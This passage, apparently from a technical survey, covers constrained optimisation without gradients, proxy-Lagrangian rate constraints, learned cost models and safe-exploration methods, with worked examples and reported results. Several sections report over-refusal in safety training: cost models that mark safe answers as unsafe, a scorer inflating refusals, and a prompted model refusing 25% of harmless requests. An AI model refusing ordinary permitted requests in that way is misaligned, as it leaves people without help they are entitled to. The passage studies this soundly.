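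Zhou and colleagues tested a convex problem with 100 electricity loads. Estimating all 100 slopes at every step took an average of 1,459 evaluations to get within 1% of the best cost and 4,325 to reduce the constraint violation to 0.1 kilowatts. Estimating a random block of five slopes at each step took 1,479 and 1,489 evaluations to reach the same two targets. The methods also converged on a problem with 168 variables, although it was non-convex and the theory doesn't cover it.

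### Choosing the multiplier from measured slopes

Neither method controls how much a policy violates the limit on the way to the solution. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization*, choose the multiplier at each step so that the violation shrinks at a set rate. Take a single requirement h(θ) = 0, and let a and b be random-direction estimates of ∇L and ∇h. The update moves the weights by −η(a + λb), which changes h by approximately

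−η(∇h·a + λ·∇h·b).

Choosing

λ = (K·h(θ) − ∇h·a) / (∇h·b)

makes this change equal to −ηK·h(θ), so each step removes a fraction ηK of the violation.

The formula depends on the unknown gradient ∇h only through the slopes of h along the known directions a and b. Measuring each slope takes two extra evaluations of h, however many weights there are. The estimates a and b may be nearly perpendicular to the true gradients. The step then does little for the task, but its effect on the constraint is still known.

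Suppose h is 0.5, its slope is −2 along a and 4 along b, and K is 1. Then λ = (0.5 + 2)/4 = 0.625. With η = 0.1, the step changes h by −0.1 × (−2 + 0.625 × 4) = −0.05, which removes 10% of the violation.

For a limit of the form g(θ) ≤ 0, the multiplier is zero unless the step needs correcting. A feasible policy may use at most a fraction ηK of its remaining slack in one step, just as the drone had to slow down as it neared the wall.

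With high probability, the violation after t steps is at most

(1 − ηK)ᵗ × (initial violation) + C₁η/K + C₂r²/K,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem. A run that starts feasible therefore stays within the last two terms of the limit at every step. This is the strongest feasibility guarantee of the three methods, though it applies to the policies that training moves to and not to the probes around them. Shrinking the step size over time removes the C₁ term in the limit, but the error from the probe distance remains.

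The guarantee assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region, the constraints are three times differentiable, and their gradients are never zero or linearly dependent. Pass/fail checks and worst-case limits don't meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't established how the method behaves when evaluations are biased or very noisy.

They describe the number of random directions per step as small because it grows mainly with the number of constraints. But with one equally steep constraint, 100 variables and 1,000 steps, their theorem requires about 680 directions per step for a 99% probability of success, while finite differences would need only 101 evaluations. For a million weights, the theorem requires only about 980 directions, far fewer than finite differences would need. However, C₁ grows with the square of the number of variables, so keeping the same bound on the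 violation would require a step size 100 million times smaller than with 100 variables.

The method violated the constraint less than earlier zeroth-order methods at a similar cost, both in a non-convex test with 100 variables and in a simulation that tuned building heating controllers to save energy without too much overheating. A variant that measures the slopes again halfway through each step did even better but needed twice as many evaluations.

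### Whether only a few directions count

None of these constrained tests has more than 1,000 variables, but people already fine-tune language models with billions of weights using function values alone. The theory suggests that this would be impractical for such large networks. The usual explanation for why it works is that only a few directions matter. The earlier slowdown of d + 2 assumed curvature L in every direction. If the loss curves in only k directions and is linear in the rest, the same calculation gives k + 2, because random movement along a linear direction doesn't raise the loss on average.

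In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with seven billion weights on Sudoku and on Countdown, a number puzzle. In each round, they made 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model, scored them on 800 problems, and moved the weights by an average of the perturbations, counting those of above-average copies positively and those of below-average copies negatively. In their linear approximation, the random movement is √((d − 1)/30) times as large as the useful movement, where d is the number of weights. For seven billion weights, that ratio is about 15,000. The model still improved steadily, which would hardly be possible if most of the random movement did harm.

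For nearly all of training, every perturbed copy scored worse than the current model. In such a large space, the perturbations all have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every score by a similar amount, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. When Dailey and colleagues used perturbations four to ten times smaller, some copies beat the current model, but training progressed much less because noise obscured the differences between scores.

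If perturbation affected the share of unsafe answers as it did the puzzle scores, a model that narrowly met a safety limit could have 30 probes that all exceeded it. The search would work only if those violations did no damage.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, offer a theoretical reason why fine-tuning can succeed. They analyze the change in the model's outputs after one training step, rather than the change in its weights, and find that the approximation error depends on the number of perturbations and the size of the output, not on the number of weights. This is consistent with the lower bound of Abronin and colleagues, which implies that some problems must require a lot of computation, but not that fine-tuning is one of them.

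An engineer can also restrict the search to k chosen directions. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization in Deep Learning Is Underexplored, Not Underpowered*, Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) show that the estimator's variance then grows with k instead of d, and that its average is the part of the gradient that lies in the chosen subspace. The size of that part depends on the directions chosen. A random subspace of 1,000 directions in a million-dimensional space contains, on average, 0.1% of the gradient's squared length, so each step needs fewer evaluations but makes much less progress. *Hyper-ES* (2026) therefore requires a small subspace that contains directions relevant to the task, and builds it from earlier descent directions.

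Low-rank fine-tuning limits the rank of the change made to each weight matrix. A rank-8 change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 65,472 degrees of freedom, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted change. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning*, search directly among changes of a fixed rank. On language-understanding tasks, their method's accuracy is competitive with that of other methods that use only function values. Even at rank 8, taking a finite difference for every degree of freedom in one such matrix would take about 45 days at a minute per evaluation, so the method still depends on random directions.

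The case is weaker for training from scratch. Liu and colleagues note that most such work with zeroth-order methods has used small networks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* pretrains a recurrent language model that uses only integer arithmetic, but attributes this to its method's ability to evaluate a very large number of perturbed copies. Evaluating that many copies is practical when each score takes a fraction of a second, but not when it takes a minute in a crash simulator or an hour of a reviewer's time.

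These language-model experiments optimise a score without a separate safety limit. The directions that matter for a task may not be the ones that matter for safety, so movement that has no effect on Sudoku might still change how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Hyper-ES* warns that repeated updates along unrelated directions can carry a model far from its pretrained weights. A safety constraint would at least have to be evaluated at every step.

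*Random-Subspace Sequential Quadratic Programming for Constrained Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Zhang and Zardini, 2026) uses subspaces for constrained problems. At each step, the algorithm draws k random directions, estimates the slopes of the loss and every constraint along them with 2k evaluations, and solves a small linearised problem similar to CPO's. If no combination of the directions satisfies the linearised constraints, the algorithm draws new directions. Zhang and Zardini assume exact slopes in their convergence proof and leave the finite-difference error to future work.

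Redrawing the directions matters because a fixed subspace may contain no feasible policy. If no rank-8 change to a model meets the safety limit, more evaluations won't find one, and noisy estimates may make it hard for the engineer to tell this from slow progress.

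## Smooth or learned stand-ins for the constraint

Estimating the gradient of a constraint g from its values can take thousands of evaluations. An engineer can often avoid this by differentiating a stand-in, a function that behaves roughly like g and has a usable gradient. If g has a formula but is flat almost everywhere, the engineer can write the stand-in by hand. If only labels or verdicts are available, a second network has to learn the stand-in from examples.

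### When the formula is known but flat

Suppose a triage model scores incoming requests, approves those with a score above 0 and passes the rest to a person. The operator allows it to approve at most 20% of requests. The share of approvals has no useful gradient because it changes only when a score crosses 0. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) call this kind of limit a rate constraint. They use the same form for fairness between groups, minimum accuracy in each country, and a cap on how many decisions change when a new model replaces an old one.

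The common remedy replaces the count of approvals with a sum of hinges, which work like Entesari and Fazlyab's ramp for degraded answers. The hinge for a request with score f is max(0, 1 + f). The average hinge is always at least the share of approvals, so any model with an average hinge of at most 0.2 meets the 20% limit.

But the hinge also penalises models that meet the limit. For example, if ten requests have scores of 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and so on down to −4.5, and training can only subtract the same amount from every score, then subtracting 2.5 leaves two scores above 0, which is exactly the permitted 20%. The top three requests then have hinges of 3, 2 and 1 and the rest have none, so the average is 0.6, three times the limit. To bring the average down to 0.2, training has to subtract 4, which leaves only one approval. The model then approves half as many requests as the operator allows,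 because a confident approval counts as more than one approval in the hinge and a near miss counts as a fraction of one.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, observed that primal-dual training needs the hinge only to update the weights, because the multiplier's update uses only the constraint's value. Their proxy-Lagrangian method updates the weights using the smooth stand-in and the multiplier using the true constraint.

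In the triage example, the model approves three requests when training has subtracted 2 from every score. The true share is 30%, so the multiplier rises and the hinge's gradient pushes the scores down further. When the subtraction reaches 2.5, the share is 20% and the multiplier stops rising, even though the average hinge is still 0.6. Training now uses the hinge only for its gradient and checks the limit against the true share.

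Let g̃ be a smooth stand-in that is never below the true constraint g, and let λ₀ and λ₁ be non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Training then looks for

θ that minimises λ₀·L(θ) + λ₁·g̃(θ), and

λ₀ and λ₁ that maximise λ₁·g(θ).

The second line moves weight from the task loss to the constraint while the policy breaks the limit, and moves it back when there is slack. If there are m limits, each has its own weight.

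The ordinary Lagrangian is a zero-sum game between the two updates, because both act on the same function and one's gain is the other's loss. The proxy-Lagrangian has two functions, so its game isn't zero-sum. The usual solution of a game is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one when the game isn't zero-sum.

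Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker equilibrium is enough. It requires that no single fixed θ would do noticeably better over the whole run than the sequence of policies that training produced. The multipliers must meet a stricter condition, low swap regret, which means that no rule for systematically moving weight between the task loss and the constraint would do noticeably better. One such rule moves all of λ₀, the weight on the task loss, to the constraint. This would raise the second function by the average of λ₀·g(θ) over the run, so that average must be at most some small ε. If the system draws a policy from the run with probability proportional to its λ₀, the expected value of the true constraint is therefore at most ε divided by the average λ₀.

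The guarantee for the task loss is weaker because it is relative to the best policy that meets the stand-in limit, so in theory the method is no better than using the hinge throughout. Any advantage has to come from the extra room that the true limit allows. The proofs also assume either that the loss and the stand-in are convex or that some routine can minimise non-convex functions almost perfectly, and ordinary neural-network training meets neither condition.

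### Why the result may be a mixture

The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from the saved ones because, without convexity, training may cycle among policies and never settle on one. The system makes a new draw for each case and uses that model's decision. If the triage limit were 25%, no single model could approve exactly that share of ten requests, but choosing with equal probability between a model that approves 20% and one that approves 30% would give that average.

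Keeping every model from a run would be impractical. Cotter and colleagues therefore measure the loss and the true constraints for each saved model, then solve a linear program to choose each model's probability so that the average loss is as low as the constraints allow. With m constraints, the solution needs at most m + 1 models.

Like any randomised policy, a mixture suits limits on averages but not limits that must hold in every run. Cotter and colleagues also note that randomised models are harder to test and debug, and that people may find a randomised decision unfair. In their experiments, the best single model from a training run often did as well as the mixture.

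### Results with true and relaxed counts

The original paper tests the method on census data, where a linear model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people who do, the model had to make positive predictions for women, men, Black people and white people at no less than 95% of the overall rate. The table shows the rate for the worst-off group as a share of the overall rate:

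| Training | Test error | Worst-off group, training data | Worst-off group, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for weights and multipliers | 15.5% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Hinge for weights only | 14.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

Using the hinge throughout made the model stricter than the limit required and less accurate. The proxy-Lagrangian met the limit exactly on the training data without losing accuracy, but this left no margin, so it slightly missed the limit on new data. It therefore makes sense to train the proxy-Lagrangian against a somewhat stricter limit.

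The longer paper covers seven datasets, and its results are less clear. One task was to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same business, with 19 limits on recall and accuracy. The proxy-Lagrangian had a lower test error than using the hinge throughout (19.8% versus 25.4%), but its worst violation on test data was larger (9.0 percentage points versus 2.8). On a criminal reoffending dataset, the last model from hinge training broke the limit by 12.8 points on the training data, more than a model trained without constraints (11.5). The hinge never understates the true count, so this model can't have met the hinge limit either. Training had therefore failed to solve even the relaxed problem.

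Cotter and colleagues say the over-caution was smaller than they expected, and they call the evidence for the proxy-Lagrangian's practical advantage inconclusive. They still advise against using the hinge for both updates. They recommend either the full method or a simpler version that updates the multipliers by ordinary gradient steps on the true counts and keeps the best single model. The simpler version has no guarantee, but it is hardly more complicated than using the hinge throughout. *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) provides the proxy-Lagrangian in a PyTorch library. An earlier TensorFlow library is no longer actively maintained.

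### When a network has to learn the stand-in

When a crash simulator or a human reviewer judges whether behaviour meets the constraint, an engineer can collect examples of those verdicts and train a network, called a cost model, to predict the verdict on new behaviour.

A cost model can be used as a score. The policy produces answers or actions, the cost model rates them, and the policy-gradient estimator turns the ratings into an update. The ratings must be accurate for the behaviour the policy actually produces, but the update does not require differentiating the cost model.

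The other way is to differentiate through the cost model, from its output back to the action and from there to the policy's weights. This also works for a deterministic controller, and each sample shows how the predicted cost changes with every part of the action. But the cost model's slopes have to be right as well as its values. Suppose an action a has a true cost of a, and the model predicts a + 0.01·sin(1000a). The prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, while the true slope is always 1. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't change by a small amount, so language-model developers normally use a cost model's output as a score instead of differentiating through the model.

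Any average error in the score shifts the limit. If the cost model overstates the average cost by b, then a limit of d on the predicted cost is a limit of d − b on the true cost. If the limit is 10%, a model that overstates the rate by four percentage points enforces a limit of 6%, while one that understates it by four points permits 14%. If the model overstates the rate by more than ten points, no policy can meet the limit, because the true rate would have to be negative. Errors that cancel out on average don't shift the limit, but they can still favour the wrong answers. The bias can also change during training, as the policy moves toward behaviour that the cost model rates as safe, rightly or wrongly.

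The proxy-Lagrangian suggests a partial remedy. In each round, reviewers could judge a small sample of answers, and the team could update the multiplier from their verdicts while using the cost model to update the weights. The small sample would make the multiplier's updates noisy.

### Safe answers that a cost model marks as unsafe

Safe RLHF trained its cost model on labels of answers as safe or unsafe, and on comparisons of which of two answers is more harmful. A positive score means the answer is unsafe. Pandit and colleagues, who developed CS-RLHF, argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels, because K answers to a prompt have K labels but form K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

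Their example has a very safe answer with a fixed score of −0.9 and another safe answer that is slightly less so. Each comparison pushes the second answer's score C up, and each label pushes it down. With N comparisons and K labels, the two balance when

σ(C)·(1 + e^(C + 0.9)) = N/K,

where σ(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−C)). At C = 0.1, the left side is about 0.525 × 3.72 = 1.95. Five answers have five labels and form ten pairs, so N/K is 2. The second answer's score therefore ends slightly above 0.1, and the cost model marks a safe answer as unsafe.

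The example is less convincing than it looks because it treats all ten comparisons as being between the same two answers and counts each label only once. In the Safe RLHF loss that Pandit and colleagues quote, every comparison also includes the labels of both answers. The numbers of labels and comparisons then grow at the same rate, so N/K is 1 and the equation gives C = −0.45, which counts as safe.

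Their measurements are better evidence. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts with each of the two language models, had both cost models rate them, and asked human experts to check the answers that the cost models marked as safe:

| Source of answers | Cost model | Answers marked safe | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
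| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |

When either cost model marked an answer as safe, it was right more than 90% of the time. But the experts confirmed at least 714 safe answers in the first set and 842 in the second, so the Safe RLHF cost model correctly marked as safe at most 12% of the safe answers in the first set and 26% in the second.

The gap also appears on XSTest, an outside benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. The CS-RLHF cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the two sets of answers, close to the human judges' 0.89 and 0.92. The Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32. Pandit and colleagues attribute these low scores to the model's sensitivity to keywords. For example, it rated as unsafe a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical.

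A cutoff in the wrong place could also produce similar precision with far fewer answers marked safe. Pandit and colleagues reject this explanation and call the problem structural, but these counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the older cost model ranks answers well and only its scores are too high, lowering them would fix much of the problem.

Pandit and colleagues trained the CS-RLHF cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, rather than on comparisons. They counted anything that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. They acknowledge that the dataset is small and that binary labels ignore severity. Of the 898 answers the model marked as safe in the last row, 56 were unsafe.

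### A bias that overrides the chosen limit

In *Safety as a Budget* (November 2026), Han studied how a biased scorer affects a multiplier. Han used GRPO to train a model with two billion weights to answer requests that combine text and images. The model was allowed to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones, and each limit had its own multiplier. The scorer was an open language model with four billion weights, which Han did not train for the task. It estimated the probability that a response gave harmful help or refused the request.

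The scorer ranked harmful responses fairly well but badly overestimated refusals. On held-out responses to harmless requests, it gave an average refusal probability of 18%, while the labelled rate was 2%. With this bias of 16 percentage points, a 10% limit on the score amounts to a limit of −6% on the labelled rate. The refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 and continued to penalize refusals even though the model hardly ever refused a harmless request, which worked against the limit on harm. The rate of harmful responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts was 7.6%, compared with 8.9% without limits.

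Han shows that a multiplier can settle in three ways. If it settles between zero and its cap, the true rate equals the chosen limit minus the bias. If the true rate is already below that level, the multiplier can fall to zero, and the limit then has no effect. If the policy can't reduce the rate to that level, the multiplier stays at its cap, and the cap determines the result.

To test this, Han took a more accurate commercial scorer, Jev, and distorted its scores without changing their order. Raising a score of 0.3 to the power 0.3 gives 0.70, and raising it to the power 3 gives 0.03. Only the penalties and multipliers used the altered scores. The harm rates are averages over three training runs:

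| Scores used for the limits | Harm multiplier | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated (power 0.3) | Rose to its cap of 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | Settled between zero and the cap | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | Settled between zero and the cap | 5.8% |
| Deflated (power 3) | Fell to zero | 12.2% |

The nominal limit was 10% in every row. Without any limit, harm was 11.0%, so the deflated scores made the limit useless.

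### Calibrating the scores

To correct the open scorer, Han had a larger language model label about 200 training responses for each question. Han then used these labels to fit a function that replaces each score with the rate observed among responses with similar scores, without reversing the order of the scores. This reduced both biases to about one percentage point. The refusal multiplier then stayed near zero and no longer counteracted the harm multiplier.

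The calibrated scores are used only in the penalties and the multipliers. The basic reward keeps the raw scores because GRPO learns from the differences between responses to the same prompt, and the calibration map has flat steps that give different responses the same score. When Han calibrated Jev's scores in the basic reward as well, harm was 7.0% instead of 5.7%.

The second correction concerns the problem that Girgis and colleagues found in GRPO, where dividing the combined rewards by their standard deviation can cancel the multipliers. With raw scores, the multiplier on harm cancels completely. Han tried leaving out the division, and also tried standardising the reward and the penalty separately, as Constrained GRPO does. The table shows held-out harm with the open scorer, averaged over three runs:

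| How GRPO handles the rewards | No limits | Limits, raw scores | Limits, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them up, then standardises | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Adds them up without standardising | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Standardises separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

Calibration alone did not help in the first row, where the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without affecting the policy. With separate standardisation, calibration accounts for 2.8 points of the drop from 8.9% to 4.8%. Refusals of 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the same harmless requests.

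The 10% limit does not fully explain the low harm rate. In one calibrated run, 3.2% of responses to harmful training prompts were harmful during the last 20 of 80 steps, so the multiplier was probably still falling when training stopped. A longer run might have let harm rise back toward 10%.

Calibration also makes the limit depend on the source of the labels. The language model that labelled the responses for the map also judged the final tests. A human annotator who checked 200 responses found that the model missed 28% of the harmful ones. False alarms offset most of this, so the overall harm rate was 9.9% by the model's labels and 11.2% by the annotator's. When Han fitted the map to labels from a different language model, harm was 6.6% instead of 6.1% without standardisation, a difference small enough to be noise.

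The open scorer's refusal bias stayed between 14 and 18 percentage points throughout a run, but its harm bias changed with the policy. Early in training, the scorer understated harm by 24 points. Han therefore used the labelled responses from an entire training run, so that the map covered later policies as well as the first. If a policy moves beyond that range, the team needs new labels.

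## Safe updates from evaluations alone

An engineer who already has a safe policy does not need a learned approximation of the constraint. They can move away from that policy in short steps and evaluate the real constraint along the way, though deciding how far to move is hard.

### Combining past updates

Cao and colleagues address this with sampling-based weight-space projection, which needs a gradient only for the task loss.

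Training starts from a backup controller that engineers have certified as safe but that may perform poorly. The policy's action is the backup's action plus the output of a neural network. The network's last layer starts at zero, so the first policy behaves exactly like the backup. The backup stays fixed while the network learns, because a simple controller is easier to certify than a deep network.

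In each round, the method takes an ordinary gradient step on the task loss and evaluates g at the result. It stores the proposed update and its constraint value alongside those from recent rounds. It then searches for the combination of stored updates closest to the new proposal that still meets the limit, given a bound on how sharply g can curve.

Let Δ₁, …, Δₘ be the stored updates, measured from the current weights θ, and let g₁, …, gₘ be the constraint values there. The new step is Σ ξᵢΔᵢ, where the method chooses the numbers ξᵢ. If g were a straight slope, its value after the step would be g(θ) + Σ ξᵢ(gᵢ − g(θ)). To allow for curvature, Cao and colleagues assume that within a trust region g differs from its straight-line approximation by at most ½ℓ‖Δ‖² after a step Δ. The step must then satisfy

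g(θ) + Σ ξᵢ(gᵢ − g(θ)) + ½ℓ·(‖Σ ξᵢΔᵢ‖² + Σ |ξᵢ|·‖Δᵢ‖²) ≤ 0.

The curvature bound ℓ appears in two terms because curvature affects both the value of g after the new step and the slopes inferred from the stored values. If there are several limits, each has its own condition of this form. Finding the permitted step closest to the proposal is a convex problem with one unknown per stored update, so its size doesn't depend on the number of network weights.

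Suppose g is −0.2 now and would be 0.3 after the full proposed update, which has length 1, and let ℓ = 0.2. If the proposal is the only stored update, ξ is the fraction of it to keep, and the condition becomes

−0.2 + 0.5ξ + 0.1(ξ² + ξ) ≤ 0.

This holds up to ξ = √11 − 3, so the method takes about 32% of the update. Linear interpolation between −0.2 and 0.3 would allow 40%, which could exceed the limit. For example, the function −0.2 + 0.6ξ − 0.1ξ² has the same values at ξ = 0 and ξ = 1 and satisfies the same curvature bound, but it equals 0.024 at ξ = 0.4.

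Other stored updates can allow more progress. If an earlier update of length 1, perpendicular to the proposal, would lower g to −0.6, the best combination takes 41% of the proposal and 22% of the earlier update. Because the earlier update lowers g, the combination can include more of the proposal.

A line search then shortens the step, if necessary, until the task loss falls. Shortening the step doesn't endanger the limit, because any shorter step in the same direction also satisfies the condition. The method then evaluates g at the new weights. If they break the limit, it raises ℓ by a fixed factor and solves the problem again. In the one-update example, doubling ℓ to 0.4 would reduce the step to 27%.

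This last check matters more for safety than the curvature bound. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that ℓ is hard to compute for neural policies, and they start from a rough estimate based on sampled updates. But a policy that fails the check never replaces the current one, so every accepted policy meets the limit in the tested scenarios even if ℓ is wrong. A poor estimate of ℓ only wastes evaluations or makes the steps too short.

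When the first candidate passes, a round needs only two new evaluations, however large the network is. But the method measures g only along its recent updates, so training can stall at the limit even when an untried direction would safely improve task performance. Cao and colleagues name this conservatism as the method's main limitation.

### Two small experiments

In the first experiment, a network learned the function sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4 for every x from −3 to 3. The function peaks at about 1.95, so a perfect fit would break the limit. The backup policy always outputs zero. With projection, the network followed the function where it stayed within the limits and levelled off at the limit elsewhere, with no violations.

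Cao and colleagues compared their method with a linear violation penalty, which did not keep the output strictly within the limit. They call the comparison "not fully fair", because the penalty used the gradient of the constraint and their method did not. The comparison is also weak evidence about penalties in general, because they show results for only one weight, 1. That weight wasn't obviously too low, since around the highest peak, raising the output near one checked point lowers the task loss at a rate of about 0.04 but raises the penalty at a rate of 1. The violations may therefore come from the training steps, in which case a smaller step size or a slightly stricter limit might have removed them.

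In the second experiment, the policy set the acceleration of a point mass, and the backup controller reliably brought the mass to rest at a target. The policy had to imitate an expert that Cao and colleagues had deliberately made aggressive and erratic, so that it failed to reach the target from a substantial share of starting states. The constraint required an energy-like Lyapunov function to keep falling at a minimum rate. The learned policy moved toward the expert's behaviour but could still reach the target from the states that the backup could handle. These results show that the method rejects harmful updates, but they are plots for a system with only two state variables and do not show that it would work on a large policy.

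The safety claims also depend on which situations the check covers. In the first experiment, it covered 64 evenly spaced values of x. Between two of them, a peak as sharp as the target function's could rise about 0.06 above the limit undetected. For control tasks, Cao and colleagues leave the best way to choose test scenarios to future work.

The method also evaluates each proposal before correcting it, so it can run unsafe policies. In the worked example, it has to run the policy with g = 0.3 to find that only 32% of the update is acceptable. Candidates that fail the final check are also unsafe, and the method has to run them to find that out. The evaluations should therefore be done in a simulator, and the constraint must be relaxable, meaning that a policy can violate it and still be evaluated.

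Two related works avoid these trial runs by certifying a region of weights in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes the largest connected region in which every model provably meets a specification. Any training method can then be used, as long as an update that leaves the region is moved back into it. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this to policies that must learn a new task without becoming unsafe in the old one. It clips each weight separately, so if the certified range for a weight is 0.2 to 0.5 and an update would set it to 0.6, the weight becomes 0.5. The proof covers only the original task, and it must hold for infinitely many policies, which a finite list of constraint values can't establish without further assumptions.

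### A barrier near the limit

If the evaluations take place on a real machine, the trial policies must be safe as well. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, achieve this with LB-SGD, which minimises

L(θ) − η·log(−g(θ)),

where η is a small positive number. The second term grows without bound as g approaches zero from below. In the earlier problem of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the minimiser is 0.952 for η = 0.1 and 0.995 for η = 0.01, so the search stays inside the limit and gets closer to it as η shrinks.

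A long step could still jump over the barrier. LB-SGD therefore limits the length of each step to at most

s / (2a + √(sM)),

where s is the slack −g(θ), a is the steepness of g along the step and M bounds its curvature. This leaves at least half of the slack. With a slack of 0.2, a steepness of 0.5 and a curvature bound of 0.2, the longest step is 0.17. A similar rule limits how far the random probes for estimating gradients may go, so the probes are safe too.

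These guarantees require more prior knowledge than the projection method does. The engineer must have a starting policy that satisfies the constraints with some slack, upper bounds on the slope and curvature of the constraint, and an estimate of the measurement noise. Near the boundary, some direction must also lead away from all the nearby limits at once. Under these conditions, every policy that LB-SGD runs is safe with a chosen high probability. But if the curvature bound is too low, the algorithm may run an unsafe policy before anyone notices the error.

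Non-convex problems require on the order of d²/ε⁷ evaluations, where d is the number of weights and ε is the accuracy, so halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by 128. One reason is that the barrier's gradient has the slack in its denominator, so the algorithm needs more precise measurements as it approaches the boundary. For example, if the measured slack is 0.02 with an error of 0.01, the push away from the limit could be anywhere from 33η to 100η times the slope of g.

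Usmanova and colleagues also trained a policy with about 588,400 weights to steer a simulated robot to a goal past obstacles. The robot started with a safe policy from an easier version of the task. LB-SGD kept it safe when the task became harder, while an augmented Lagrangian broke the limit as it relearned its multiplier. LB-SGD's final policies performed slightly worse. The experiment is encouraging evidence for the barrier, but it doesn't test learning from values alone, because the gradients came from a learned model of the environment. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind their proof don't all hold in this experiment. Their largest black-box test had 20 variables.

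A successor, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026), applies the barrier to human feedback. It requires every policy that runs during training to be safe, including the probes. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, uses no reward or cost model. Several people judge whether each rollout is acceptable, and the algorithm converts their approval rate into a safety margin. Under one common model of human choice, 62% approval corresponds to a margin of about 0.5. The algorithm estimates slopes from people's comparisons of a rollout from the current policy with one from a slightly altered policy. Both rollouts use the same random seed, so they are identical until the two policies first choose different actions, which removes much of the noise.

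Earlier methods of this kind tried one random direction per update. This gives an estimate that is correct on average, but it isn't enough to certify that a particular update is safe, so ZO-LBPG averages over many directions. In the experiments, ZO-LBPG stayed within the limit throughout training. A primal-dual method repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer than ZO-LBPG to the best reward.

The theory requires an enormous amount of feedback. The bound on the number of human judgments is of order 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the accuracy and d is the number of policy weights. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading term doesn't depend on d, but the second term is larger unless ε is below 1/d⁵. If all the constants were 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 with a 10-weight policy would take about a trillion judgments.

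### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation gets more information from each evaluation by fitting a statistical model to all of them. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which estimates the slack at every setting as μ, with uncertainty σ. SafeOpt, a popular safe version, takes μ − βσ as a lower bound on the slack, where β sets the level of caution. It combines this with a limit on how fast the slack can change between settings. For example, if the slack at one setting is at least 0.3 and can't fall by more than 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.15 of it is safe.

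SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might lead to new safe ones. If its assumptions hold, it finds the best setting reachable through safe ones with high probability. LB-SGD is guaranteed to find only a local solution unless the problem is convex.

The guarantee depends on β being large enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that, to the best of their knowledge, every existing implementation used a rule of thumb instead of a valid value, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested the consequences on one function of a single variable, with 10,000 runs for each choice:

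| Choice of β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Constant value of 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, correct norm | 0 |
| Valid formula, norm set too low | 1,338 |

The formula was meant to allow violations in at most 100 runs, or 1%. It needs an upper bound on the norm in the last two rows, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, which measures roughly how large and how wiggly a function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this bound from what engineers normally know about a system, and a very high guess can stop the search from exploring at all.

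The 29% failure rate in the first row is not typical of SafeOpt. In a related test with 100 functions, a β of 2 gave invalid bounds for 27% of datasets on average, but the share varied greatly between functions. Still, the experiment shows that the usual implementations lack the guarantee described in the theory. An engineer can't fix this by tuning β on the real machine, because the tuning runs would also have to be safe.

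Fiedler and colleagues propose a fix called LoSBO, which does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. If a setting has a measured slack of 0.5, the measurement error is at most 0.1 and the slack changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, every setting within (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2 is safe. This guarantee is deterministic, and β affects only how well the method explores. The engineer still needs a correct slope bound, but can sometimes get one from physics or a detailed simulation. There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best setting, though it did well in their experiments.

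*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead keeps the norm, estimates an upper bound on it from data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

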